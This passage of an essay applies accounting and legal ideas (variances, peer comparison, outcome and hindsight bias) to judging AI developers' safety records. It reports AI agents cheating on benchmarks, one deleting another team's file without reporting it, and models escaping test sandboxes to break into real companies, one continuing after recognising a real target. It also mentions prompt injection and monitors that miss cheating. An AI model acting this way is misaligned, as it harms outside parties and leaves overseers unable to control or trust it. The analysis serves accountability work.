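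Evaluators can get more evidence by studying smaller failures that happen more often. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a model is to give a dangerous answer to each of a few hundred test questions, even if it usually refuses. They then use the riskiest questions to forecast what will happen with many more. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer about a failure that ordinary tests would miss, but they would not reliably separate a 1% risk from a 3% one.

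### But the developer chose the volume

Adjusting the standard for volume excuses Cedar for six incidents, even though Cedar may have sought those conversations by cutting its prices, advertising and buying more servers. Yahya-Zadeh similarly criticizes ordinary flexible budgets for excusing managers even when sales collapse. Cedar also can't claim to have been surprised, since Jones and colleagues show that developers can forecast how some risks grow with use.

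Users also have some control over the result. In data from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. A developer designs its product partly to encourage heavier use, so it shares control of the increase.

Marketing researchers have also tried to divide changes in volume by cause. Hulbert and Toy, whose 1977 work Yahya-Zadeh summarises, treated market size as outside a marketing manager's control and the firm's market share as within it. If use of all chatbots had grown by 40%, Cedar would have had 140 million conversations by keeping its share. The other 20 million, with two expected incidents, would have come from increasing its share. But if those users came from an equally risky rival chatbot, Cedar's two expected incidents would only have replaced two at the rival. The growth in share, which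 Cedar controlled more, may therefore matter less for public safety than the growth in the market.

Evaluators should judge the decision to grow separately from the safety of each conversation, and should also ask whether growth called for more precautions. Suppose a filter costs $3 million a year and prevents 30% of incidents. At 100 million conversations, it prevents three incidents, at a cost of $1 million per incident prevented. At 160 million, it prevents 4.8, at $625,000 each. A precaution that was too expensive at the old volume may be reasonable at the new one, so holding Cedar to the same rate of 0.10 incidents per million conversations may be too lenient. However Cedar's conduct is judged, more people were injured as Cedar grew, which is one reason some favour strict liability.

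### Who restates the standard?

Cordwell warns that revised standards are open to a "common manipulation", in which firms leave the revised price high enough for their managers to beat it. Cedar would be tempted to overstate its unavoidable rate in a similar way, since nobody can observe that rate directly. At 0.125 incidents per million, Cedar has six incidents left to explain. At 0.15 it would have two, and at 0.1625 none, so a fairly modest exaggeration would be enough to clear it.

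A planning variance excuses a developer only if good planning would also have missed the problem. In a factory, one person may write the budget and another run the production line, so it can make sense to excuse the second for the first one's mistakes. Cedar did both jobs, so if a careful forecaster would have seen the new attack coming, Cedar may be at fault for releasing the model when it did, even though no developer could have blocked the attack after the release.

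Managers can also use variances against their own staff. In *Variance Reporting and the Delegation of Blame*, Armstrong (1989) studied a system for reporting labour costs and suggested that such systems survive partly because they help senior managers shift blame to their subordinates. At Cedar, executives might blame the safety team for the six remaining incidents after cutting its budget themselves.

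Cedar could make manipulation harder by writing down, before the year begins, what kinds of event will justify revising the unavoidable rate and what evidence it will need. It could apply the same rules when better defences appear, and lower the rate. Someone outside the company could set the revised rate, perhaps by looking at what happened to other developers. Cedar should also publish the original rate and every step of the revision, so that a reader who rejects the excuse about the attack can add the four incidents back to the count. The unavoidable rate would still be an estimate, so evaluators should check whether a somewhat lower rate would change their verdict.

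### Who counts the incidents?

All of this arithmetic starts from a count of incidents, which varies widely between databases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares two public ones. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in several languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. The AI Incident Database also leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, so a famous American developer could look worse in it than an obscure one with the same record.

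A developer's own counts have a similar problem. Suppose Cedar finds all 26 of its incidents, while a rival that also had 26 finds only three-quarters of them. The rival will report 19 or 20 and appear to have met the standard. If a regulator then punishes Cedar for its higher number, both companies learn to look less carefully.

One remedy is to have somebody else search too. Suppose Cedar finds 26 incidents and an outside team, searching independently, finds 20, of which 16 are also on Cedar's list. The outside team found 16 of Cedar's 26, or about 62%. If it found the same share of all incidents, the true total is 20 divided by 0.62, or about 32. The total is probably higher, because both searches will tend to find the same conspicuous cases.

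However, a regulator could not simply compare this larger total with the standard of 20. If Cedar based its standard on the incidents its own monitoring usually catches, the standard is too low for the same reason as the count, and the regulator would have to correct both.

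## Comparing a developer with its peers

Cedar estimated that a new attack on chatbots raised its unavoidable rate from 0.10 to 0.125 incidents per million conversations. We can check that estimate against its rivals' records. Suppose four other developers ran similar chatbots and the attack reached all of them. If their incident rates also rose by about a quarter, Cedar's estimate looks right. If their rates rose by only a tenth, the attack accounts for 1.6 of Cedar's extra incidents instead of four, leaving Cedar to explain 8.4 incidents instead of six.

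In accounting, relative performance evaluation means judging a party against peers who faced the same conditions. A common shock, which is an outside event that affects the whole peer group, shows up in every member's record, while one developer's carelessness or bad luck shows up mainly in its own.

### How much of the peer average to subtract

Write a developer's result, such as its rate of serious incidents, as the sum of three parts:

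x = a + c + e

Here a is the effect of the developer's own conduct, c is the common shock, and e is noise, meaning luck that affects only that developer. Let s be the variance of the shock and v the variance of the noise. An evaluator trying to infer a from x alone faces luck with variance s + v.

An evaluator can estimate the shock by averaging the results of n peers who faced it, each with independent noise of variance v. The peers' individual luck partly cancels out, so the error in this estimate has variance v/n. This assumes, for now, that the evaluator knows how careful these peers usually are.

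The evaluator can subtract some fraction b of this average from the developer's result. This removes part of the shock but brings in some of the peers' noise. The luck that remains has a statistical variance of

(1 − b)²s + v + b²v/n

The first term is the shock left over, the second is the developer's own noise, which no comparison can remove, and the third is the noise that came in with the peers. Raising b shrinks the first term and enlarges the third. The total is smallest when (1 − b)s = b·v/n, which gives

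b = s/(s + v/n)

The best weight is therefore the share of the peer average's variance that comes from the shared shock. The evaluator should subtract nearly all of the average if peers' results vary mostly because of the shock, and very little of it if they vary mostly because of each peer's own luck.

Suppose a year brings a major new attack, so that s = 4 and v = 1, and the evaluator has five peers. Without the peers, the statistical variance of luck is 5. The best weight on the peers' average is 4/4.2, or 0.95, and the comparison cuts the statistical variance to 1.19, of which 1 is the developer's own noise.

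In a quieter year, with s = 0.2, v = 1 and only two peers, the variance starts at 1.2. Subtracting the whole peer average raises it to 1.5, which is worse than making no comparison. The best weight on the peer average is 0.29, which lowers the variance only to 1.14.

| Number of peers | Large shock (s = 4): best weight | Luck remaining, from 5 | Small shock (s = 0.2): best weight | Luck remaining, from 1.2 | Small shock, subtracting the whole average |
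|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.44 | 0.29 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Subtracting the whole average helps only if the number of peers is greater than v/s. With the small shock, five peers only break even.

Alder and Birch are an extreme case because whether a particular user acts on a dangerous answer is almost entirely luck. A judge who compared Alder's one injury with Birch's none would therefore roughly double the effect of luck on the judgment.

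### An industry with few peers

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so each developer has few peers. This matters a great deal when the shock is small. The table suggests that it matters less when the shock is large, because comparing a developer with even one peer then removes most of the luck.

The size of v also depends on what the evaluator counts. A rate based on billions of conversations has little noise, so comparing two or three large developers may be enough to show that a new jailbreak affected all developers. Disasters are so rare that a developer may never have one, which makes v so large relative to s that comparison is almost useless.

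A small group has another weakness. The evaluator rarely knows how careful the peers were, so one reckless rival out of two can make an average developer look excellent, though one out of twenty would barely matter. If the peers' care varies with variance w, the error in the peer average grows from v/n to (v + w)/n. For the large shock considered earlier, with two peers and w = 3, the luck remaining after the best adjustment is 2.33, compared with 1.44 if the evaluator knew how careful the peers were.

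The noise in peers' records may not be independent either. If three of Cedar's four rivals rent computing from the same provider and Cedar does not, an outage there affects all three of their records at once, so the evaluator has closer to two independent comparisons than four.

### Do boards filter out luck?

Company boards can apply this idea to their chief executives, and *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2000) tests whether they do. If a board knows the price of crude oil and the executive has no influence over it, simple theory predicts that the executive's pay should not depend on it.

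The researchers had data on the 51 largest US oil companies from 1977 to 1994. They estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price could predict, then measured how the chief executive's pay responded to that predicted part. When shareholders' wealth rose by 1% for any reason, pay rose by about 0.38%. When it rose by 1% because of oil prices, pay rose by about 0.35%. An accounting measure of performance gave a less precise result, but it also ruled out that boards removed all the effect of luck from pay.

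Bertrand and Mullainathan then studied 792 large corporations in many industries between 1984 and 1991. They measured luck in two ways, by exchange rate movements and by the average performance of the rest of the industry. Pay again responded to luck about as strongly as to performance in general. This held even for salary and bonuses, which a board can adjust as it likes.

A board might sensibly reward an executive for foreseeing an oil boom, but the study measured the average company, and an executive who did no better than other oil executives showed no special foresight. A company may also have to pay oil executives more during a boom because they become more valuable to other employers, but that should be true whoever sits on its board. Large shareholders on the board reduced pay for luck by between 23% and 33%, which suggests that boards can filter luck out of pay when a member has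 a reason to insist on it.

Davis and Hausman (2020) found in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* that this pattern had lasted. At 78 US oil and gas companies over 24 years, a 10% rise in oil prices went with a 2% rise in executive pay. The effect was larger where more company insiders sat on the board. Pay also rose more when oil prices rose than it fell when they dropped. Bertrand and Mullainathan had seen signs of this asymmetry too. Average pay and the oil price moved in opposite directions in five of the 17 years they charted, and the price fell in all five.

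An AI developer's board could make the same mistake by paying its head of safety a bonus for a year in which nobody happened to invent a new attack, then accepting "everyone was hit" as an excuse the next year.

Later evidence is more favorable to boards. In *Product Market Peers and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jayaraman, Milbourn and colleagues (2021) attribute earlier weak results to poorly chosen peers. They grouped companies by how similar their products were, and studied both the pay and the dismissal of chief executives. On average, companies removed part of the common shock to their share returns. Companies with more peers removed more of it, and those with a large number removed all of it. This is the direction the formula predicts, since the best weight approaches one as n grows.

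Bertrand and Mullainathan had argued that the choice of peers was probably not the problem, because pay responded to every kind of luck they tested. The two findings can both be true. The price of oil is public and can be measured without a peer group, so bad measurement does not easily explain its effect on pay. But boards may still be better at noticing that a company fell behind close rivals than at working out how oil prices affected its profits. Either way, the evidence gives the least reason to expect boards to filter out luck completely in an industry with few leading companies.

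Tice examines when the comparison is worth making in *The Role of Common Risk in the Effectiveness of Explicit Relative Performance*. Her model compares the common risk that peers remove with the noise they add, as the two worked cases do. In her data, companies that wrote peer comparison into executive pay did better than similar companies that did not, when they were highly exposed to common risk and their chosen peers captured much of it. They also took more risk and were less likely to invest too little. Shareholders may welcome that, but an AI regulator might not, because part of the extra risk could fall on people outside the company.

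### Choosing the peers, and changing them

A company that picks its own peers can pick ones that make it look good. American companies often disclose one list of peers for comparing executive pay and another for comparing company performance. A self-interested executive would like both lists to contain companies that pay well and perform badly. According to *Peer Firm Selection and Executive Compensation* (2025), more than half of the peers at companies that disclosed both lists served both purposes. Using the same peers for both was associated with higher pay, weaker performance and a weaker link between the two. Companies that scored high on the study's index of self-serving peer selection also tended to have poorer share performance afterwards.

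An AI developer could make itself look better by choosing which peers it is compared with. It could compare its jailbreak record with that of open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, and its spending on safety with that of start-ups. Whoever relies on the comparison should choose the peers before the results come in.

Comparing companies also changes how they treat one another. In SF Magazine, researchers describe a study of the largest US companies from 2006 to 2017. Some companies had named each other as peers, so that each one's executives gained when the other did badly. Companies with the most overlap of this kind tended to have lower margins. They also took about 36% more competitive actions a year, such as price cuts, product launches and lawsuits, than companies that used peer comparison but had no overlap.

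A safety ranking would make every AI developer on it a peer of the others. A developer that discovers a dangerous jailbreak could warn its rivals, but it would lose its lead by doing so. The economists Gibbons and Murphy, whom Bertrand and Mullainathan cite, list sabotage and collusion among the ways people can influence the group they are judged against. Keeping quiet about a shared weakness is a mild form of sabotage. Collusion might be even easier, since a ranking will not expose anyone if all the developers agree to skip the same expensive test. A regulator can discourage developers from keeping quiet by giving them credit for warnings that other developers use.

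### Adjusting for a shop's location

Some developers have no good peers. A company whose chatbot serves mainly teenagers or hospital patients faces different risks from one that sells coding tools. Accountants had the same problem when comparing shops in a chain, and an early solution did not require identical shops.

In the 1968 dissertation *An Environmental Model for Performance Measurement in Multi-Outlet Businesses*, Kinney studied the catalogue shops of a national American retailer. Managers did not choose their shop's location, the age of its building or the wealth of its neighbours. Kinney used local incomes, competition, the condition of the premises and the number of catalogues sent out to estimate each shop's expected results, and counted the difference between the expected and actual results as the manager's contribution. Location and facilities mattered much more than differences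 between managers, so ranking managers by their shops' profits would mostly have ranked the sites.

An evaluator could estimate a developer's expected incidents in the same way, from the share of minors among its users, the share of medical conversations, the languages people use and whether the model can spend money. But the evaluator could mistake the developer's choices for conditions outside its control. Unlike a shop manager, who has to take the shop that head office assigns, a developer decides whether to offer a chatbot to teenagers. Adjusting for teenage users is fair when judging how well the developer protected them, but it should not excuse the decision to let them in with weak age checks.

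Kinney's method also needs many shops. With six developers and ten characteristics, a model could attribute every difference between the developers to those characteristics, and no developer would be held responsible for any of the differences.

### Twenty models on the same test

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by testing every model under the same conditions. The security company Gray Swan does this for cheating by AI agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker covers 20 models and reports how often each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

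OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Two Anthropic models tied at 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All the models faced the same scenarios, so scenario difficulty cannot explain the gaps.

Cheating rates vary much more than we would expect if cheating were simply a by-product of current technology. The best score shows that at least one developer can now build a capable agent that rarely cheats on these tasks. A developer whose model cheats in half of its runs therefore cannot plausibly say that nothing could be done.

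The tracker is weaker evidence of how much each developer controlled, or when. Gray Swan puts two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 8.0% and 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. One company's models can differ more from each other than from a rival's, so a single score is a poor summary of a company's care. Each developer now knows that a low rate is possible, but a low rate in a model from November 2026 does not prove that anyone knew how to achieve it when an earlier model came out.

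Small differences are not reliable either. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rate could easily be twice or half that of a close rival. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

The wording of the task also matters. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. A strict set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The models were the same, so much of the cheating depended on whoever wrote the instructions, who in real use is often the deployer. Four models cheated more under some of the anti-cheating instructions, so a ranking made with one prompt may not hold with another.

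Using the same detector for every model does not guarantee equal treatment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. If the monitor missed the same share of cases for every developer, the ranking would stay the same. But it might miss more cheating by models that give more convincing reasons for what they did, so their developer could rank better than it should.

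Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It also sells private evaluations to developers, although Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### The same failure at several developers

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. OpenAI was the first, in July. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later added a fourth. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Meta also had a case and that on 18 September Google confirmed three incidents from May.

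Suppose five developers each have three safety incidents. Each one's peer average is also three, so subtracting it from the developer's own count leaves zero, and applying the formula mechanically would excuse all five. The result is the same whether a common shock hit them all, they all hired the same faulty supplier, or they all neglected the same simple check. The formula removes whatever the group has in common, so the evaluator has to find out separately whether that was luck.

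If an unforeseeable outside event caused a failure, we would expect it to have also affected developers with different suppliers and habits, and careful developers to have fared no better than others. OpenAI's July case partly fits this description. Its models escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But the flaw caused no harm until a model exploited it, and OpenAI had built the models and chosen to test their hacking skills. The general rise in models' abilities is also not an outside event for the companies causing it.

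The supplier, Irregular, explains much more. This outside company was running the test that Google's models were taking, and it also ran tests involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google's models were supposed to have no internet access, but they did, and the fictional company that Gemini had to attack shared its name with a real one. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues had led to the incidents at other developers, and that Irregular had since fixed all known issues on its side.

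A better-configured test at Irregular would not have prevented two other incidents. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by a different route, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

A shared supplier is also a poor excuse, because each developer chose Irregular and could have checked its work. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that either it or Irregular could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the records more closely afterwards. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side was unsure how the other expected the tests to run.

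The dates also suggest shared carelessness. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January and Google's three in May, yet Irregular says it notified the affected developers only in late July. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. The disclosure made the search easier by showing what to look for, though Anthropic still missed one incident. But nobody needed the disclosure to test whether a supposedly isolated machine could reach the internet.

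In most of these cases, a supplier's mistake probably made the failure possible, and a common habit of trusting the supplier probably let the problem persist for months. An evaluator should not excuse either as bad luck when assessing a developer's record.

When an evaluator knows that several developers' models had the same unintended internet access, comparing what the models did with it can still reveal more about the developers. According to Sabin, Google's model stopped when it realised that it had reached real companies, while at least one of Anthropic's recognised a real target and carried on. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and in September concluded that the models' own behaviour was also at fault. The targets were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it is fairer than counting break-ins, which favours developers that search their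 records less.

### The tugs without radios

If every developer had skipped the check on internet access, would skipping it be reasonable? American courts answered a similar question in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters had not heard the storm warnings. Other tugs on the route had heard them and taken shelter.

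Radio receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, but according to the appeals court only one tug line supplied them, and the rest left it to their crews. Judge Learned Hand held that this common practice did not settle whether the tug owners had taken enough care, because a whole trade might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He thought common practice was usually a good guide to what is prudent, but that a trade cannot set its own test and a court must finally decide what care requires.

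Kinney took the opposite position for shop managers. He wrote that someone working at half of peak efficiency should still receive the top reward if everybody else did worse. This makes sense for a retailer dividing up bonuses, since it only needs to know which managers to encourage, but much less for the owner of a sunken barge, who gains nothing from learning that other tugs were equally unprepared.

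The fact that one peer does better therefore counts for more than the fact that many do not. A single tug line with radios was strong evidence that radios were practical, while many tugs without radios were only weak evidence that tugs did not need them. Likewise, one model that cheats in 0.8% of runs is strong evidence that a low rate is possible.

Custom does have some value as a defence. The people in a trade usually know more than a judge about what a precaution costs and what it might disrupt, and if hardly anyone uses it, there may be a good reason. That argument is strongest when the trade itself bears the losses, or when its customers can pay extra for more care. The companies that the AI models broke into were not customers and had no say in how anyone ran the tests. The two that Anthropic managed to reach in July did not know about the break-ins until it told them. Developers had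 little reason to consider those companies' losses when their common practices formed, so those practices are poor evidence of how much care was worth taking.

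## How knowing the outcome distorts judgment

When Judge Hand decided that the tugs should have carried radios, he already knew that two barges had sunk. Most people who judge an AI developer will also know the outcome, because inquiries usually start after an injury. The injury is evidence about how careful the developer was, but evaluators tend to give it too much weight.

### One release, three effects

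Suppose a regulator is deciding whether Alder took enough care before it released its chatbot. At first, she thinks there is a 20% chance that Alder was careless. After she learns that a user was injured, her estimate rises to 70%. This rise is an example of the outcome effect, which is any change in how someone judges a decision that comes from knowing how it turned out.

Part of the rise is reasonable, since careless developers injure people more often than careful ones. Outcome bias is any rise beyond what the injury shows about the decision. If the injury justifies a rise to 50%, the remaining 20 points are outcome bias.

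Hindsight bias means overestimating how likely an event looked before it happened. Suppose the evidence on release day pointed to a risk of about 1%, but the regulator now thinks Alder should have seen a risk of 10%. She will probably find Alder careless, because few people would approve a release with a 10% chance of injuring someone. Hindsight bias can therefore cause outcome bias. But she could also show outcome bias without hindsight bias, if she accepted that the risk looked tiny and still thought worse of the decision because somebody is in hospital.

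### How much one injury should count

Suppose that 20% of developers are careless, and that 2% of careless releases and 0.5% of careful ones cause harm. If 1,000 developers each release one model, the 200 careless developers produce four harmful releases, and the 800 careful developers also produce four. Half of the harmful releases therefore come from careless developers, so learning that a release caused harm raises the probability that its developer was careless from 20% to 50%.

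The rise depends on how much more likely the harm is with a careless developer than with a careful one. Here it is four times as likely. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* proposes the same comparison for courts. A bad outcome is useful evidence to the extent that one side's alleged facts were more likely to produce it than the other side's.

A release without harm, like a year without a disaster, is much weaker evidence. Of the 992 harmless releases, 196 come from careless developers, so a harmless release lowers the probability that its developer was careless only from 20% to 19.8%.

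The calculation also depends on what else the regulator knows. If she already puts the chance of carelessness at 5% based on Alder's test records, the same injury should raise it to about 17%. If the records prove that Alder was careful, the injury should not change her view, as Holmström's condition implies, and any outcome effect is bias.

An injury can also justify thinking that the risk was higher. Suppose a thorough review on release day would have put the risk at 2% if Alder had been careless and at 0.5% if it had been careful. Before the injury, the regulator's best estimate of that risk is 0.8%, the average over all developers. After the injury, Alder is equally likely to have been careless or careful, so her best estimate rises to 1.25%, and an estimate of 10% would be far too high.

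### The same decision with a different ending

In 1988, Baron and Hershey asked 20 people to rate the quality of medical decisions, some of which had turned out well and others badly. Each person rated decisions with both kinds of outcome. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people, but gave different outcomes to different people, which is closer to how a court works.

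In both the original study and the repeat, people rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well. The gap was between 0.21 and 0.53 standard deviations in the original and between 0.77 and 1.1 in the repeat, although the two designs require slightly different formulas. A standard deviation measures how much ratings normally vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.77 means that a random person who read about a success would give a higher rating than a random person who read about a failure about 71% of the time. For a gap of 1.1, this would happen about 78% of the time.

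Some participants said that evaluators should not consider outcomes, but their own ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations depending on the outcome (margin of error from 0.21 to 1.08).

Accountants have studied the same effect in the evaluation of managers. *The outcome effect* (Mertins, Salbador and Long, 2013) reviewed this research and noted that scholars disagree about how much of the effect is bias. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with written cases, but *Outcome effect, controllability and performance evaluation of managers* (Ghosh and Lusch, 2000) studied businesses with many outlets, where a manager's results depend partly on the site, as in Kinney's catalogue shops. Such field evidence is hard to interpret, because a superior who gives a low rating after a bad year may have seen poor work that does not appear in the researchers' data.

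Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?*, avoided this problem by studying professional footballers in matches their teams narrowly won or lost. A team that just wins has usually played about as well as one that just loses, so the result adds very little information about any one player. Coaches still gave sharply lower ratings after narrow losses, and turnover among the players tripled. This is strong evidence of bias, because the coaches had watched the matches and could learn little more from the result.

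The bias was larger when coaches had to use their own judgment to fill gaps in the objective measures of a player's performance. Measures of an AI developer's care have many gaps, so judgments of developers may also be prone to this bias. The bias was also larger for high-performing players, so a good reputation may not protect a developer from an unfair verdict after an accident.

### A drawbridge in Duluth

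In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), the best-known experiment on hindsight in law, Kamin and Rachlinski played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice and debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood unless an operator was there to raise it. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

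One group of students heard the evidence as a planning committee that had to decide whether to hire an operator. The others heard the same witnesses in a trial, after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to estimate the probability of a flood from what the city knew when it decided. Six of the 25 students on the committee (24%) wanted an operator, while 29 of the 51 in the trial (57%) held the city liable for not having one.

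Students in the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. But students who reached the same verdict gave similar estimates in both settings. The average was 16% on the committee and 18% in the trial among those who thought the city should have hired an operator, and about 7% in both among those who thought it need not have. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some students may have reached a verdict first and then picked a probability to match. A trial may also make people more inclined to assign blame, whatever they think about probabilities. The experiment therefore shows clearly that verdicts changed, but the reason for the change is less clear.

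Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the mistake may have been the committee's, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. A developer's staff could make the same mistake before a release, so a later jury's estimate is not necessarily too high just because it exceeds the staff's forecast.

Hindsight bias does not appear in every study. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning the outcome. They showed the usual bias only in memory, recalling their earlier forecasts as closer to the outcome than they had been.

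### Do judges and lawyers do better?

Oeberst and Goeckenjan tested 84 German judges, who averaged about 31 years old and had one to eight years of trial experience. All of them read the same criminal case, but only some learned what harm had followed. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, the judges who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and therefore found negligence more often. They also believed they would have foreseen the harm to a much greater extent than the judges without that knowledge actually did.

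Oeberst and Goeckenjan attribute hindsight bias to the way people look for causes. Once something has happened, people concentrate on the earlier facts that explain it and largely ignore those that pointed the other way. Suppose Alder's testers wrote 40 warnings before the release and one of them came true. An investigator who starts from the injury will find that warning quickly and may think Alder ignored an obvious danger. But on release day, a careful developer might reasonably have worried more about several of the other 39.

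*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies, with 1,729 people in total, in which legal professionals evaluated a company director's conduct. Those who knew the company had gone bankrupt thought worse of the director's actions and considered the bankruptcy more foreseeable. Both effects were stronger among people who believed in free will. This fits the researchers' suggestion that some evaluators first want to blame somebody and then come to see the outcome as foreseeable.

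Other studies suggest that judges can resist hindsight bias, at least partly. Strohmaier and colleagues cite one in which judges ignored what the police had found when deciding whether a search was justified, and another in which hindsight affected judges less than mock jurors. But a meta-analysis they cite found no difference between experts and non-experts overall, so legal training does not reliably protect against the bias. American corporate law already allows for it by limiting directors' liability for business decisions that turn out badly.

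### Moral luck

These experiments treat the influence of outcomes on judgment as an error wherever it exceeds what the outcome reveals. Some philosophers doubt that it is always an error. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) gives the example of Frank and Su, who each drive to work well rested and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. The example raises the question of whether Frank is more to blame than Su.

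According to the control principle, which Kneer and Skoczeń trace to Kant, people are morally responsible only for what they control. Frank and Su drove equally well, so they deserve the same judgment. Yet people tend to judge Frank more harshly. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in the 1970s as the problem of moral luck.

Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse about the death than any bystander, and we would think less of him if he did not. This suggests that people care about what they have done as well as what they chose. Nagel pointed out that it is hard to know where to stop once we begin to excuse people for bad luck. A developer may be careful because patient investors gave it time, while its rival had to release a product or go bankrupt. Luck also influences people's characters.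 If we excuse people for everything that depends on luck, we may have very little left to blame them for.

Defenders of the control principle can accept the lorry driver's feelings without blaming him more. Frank may owe the child's family an apology, help or money that Su does not owe anyone, but this does not make his driving worse than hers. They can also explain why people who know only the outcome blame Frank more, since a fatal accident is some evidence of bad driving. Once we know that both drivers took the same care, the accident no longer justifies blaming him more.

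Nagel's problem is harder to answer, but an evaluator can excuse luck in outcomes without excusing every other kind of luck. Whether an injury follows a release doesn't affect how good the decision to release was, because the developer had already made it. Pressure from investors, however, may have been a reason for the decision.

Kneer and Skoczeń think the supposed conflict is mostly an illusion, because most people do not blame Frank more when they can compare him with Su. They tested this in ten experiments with 2,043 people. Half of the experiments were about a strawberry farmer called Ms Russel, who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she decides to spend money on new kitchens instead of flood protection. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and two children.

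When each person read only one version, those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. They also blamed her 0.70 standard deviations more and wanted 1.18 standard deviations more punishment. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that nearly all the extra blame came from the belief that the farmer had better reason to expect a flood, but that about two-thirds of the extra punishment came directly from the outcome.

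The results changed when 84 other people read about two farmers side by side, one with a flood and one without. Over 60% blamed the two equally, and about 80% thought them equally negligent. In a second story, about a driver who speeds through a crossing, 86% assigned equal blame. But only about half wanted equal punishment in each story.

This does not settle the philosophical question, since a majority can be wrong, and about 25% still blamed the unlucky person differently. Kneer and Skoczeń explain the punishment results by punishment's other purposes, such as deterrence. The control principle still looks like the better guide to blame, because most people follow it when they can see the role of luck.

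### Can hindsight bias be rational?

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Hedden argues that once we know an event has happened, it is often reasonable to think it was more predictable than we would have thought beforehand.

The first is that the evaluator rarely knows everything the decision-maker knew. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a train derailment makes it more likely that the railway's staff had seen signs of danger, including signs the jury hasn't heard about. Likewise, an injury makes it somewhat more likely that Alder's files contain a warning.

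The second reason applies even when the evaluator has seen all the evidence, because people can be unsure what the evidence supports. Hedden imagines someone who is analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten part of a formula. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other gives 0.1%. If an exposed person then gets cancer, the first version is much more likely to be right.

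Hedden puts this in terms of expected values. Let H be the event and let S be the degree to which the earlier evidence supported it, from 0 to 1. The evaluator does not know S exactly, but can average its possible values according to how probable each one is. On one of his two definitions, a person shows hindsight bias if

E(S | H) > E(S)

This means that the person's average estimate of S is higher after learning that H happened. The regulator's estimate of Alder's risk rose in this way, from 0.8% to 1.25%, and that rise was correct. Hedden therefore uses "hindsight bias" for any upward shift, while the definition used here covers only overestimates.

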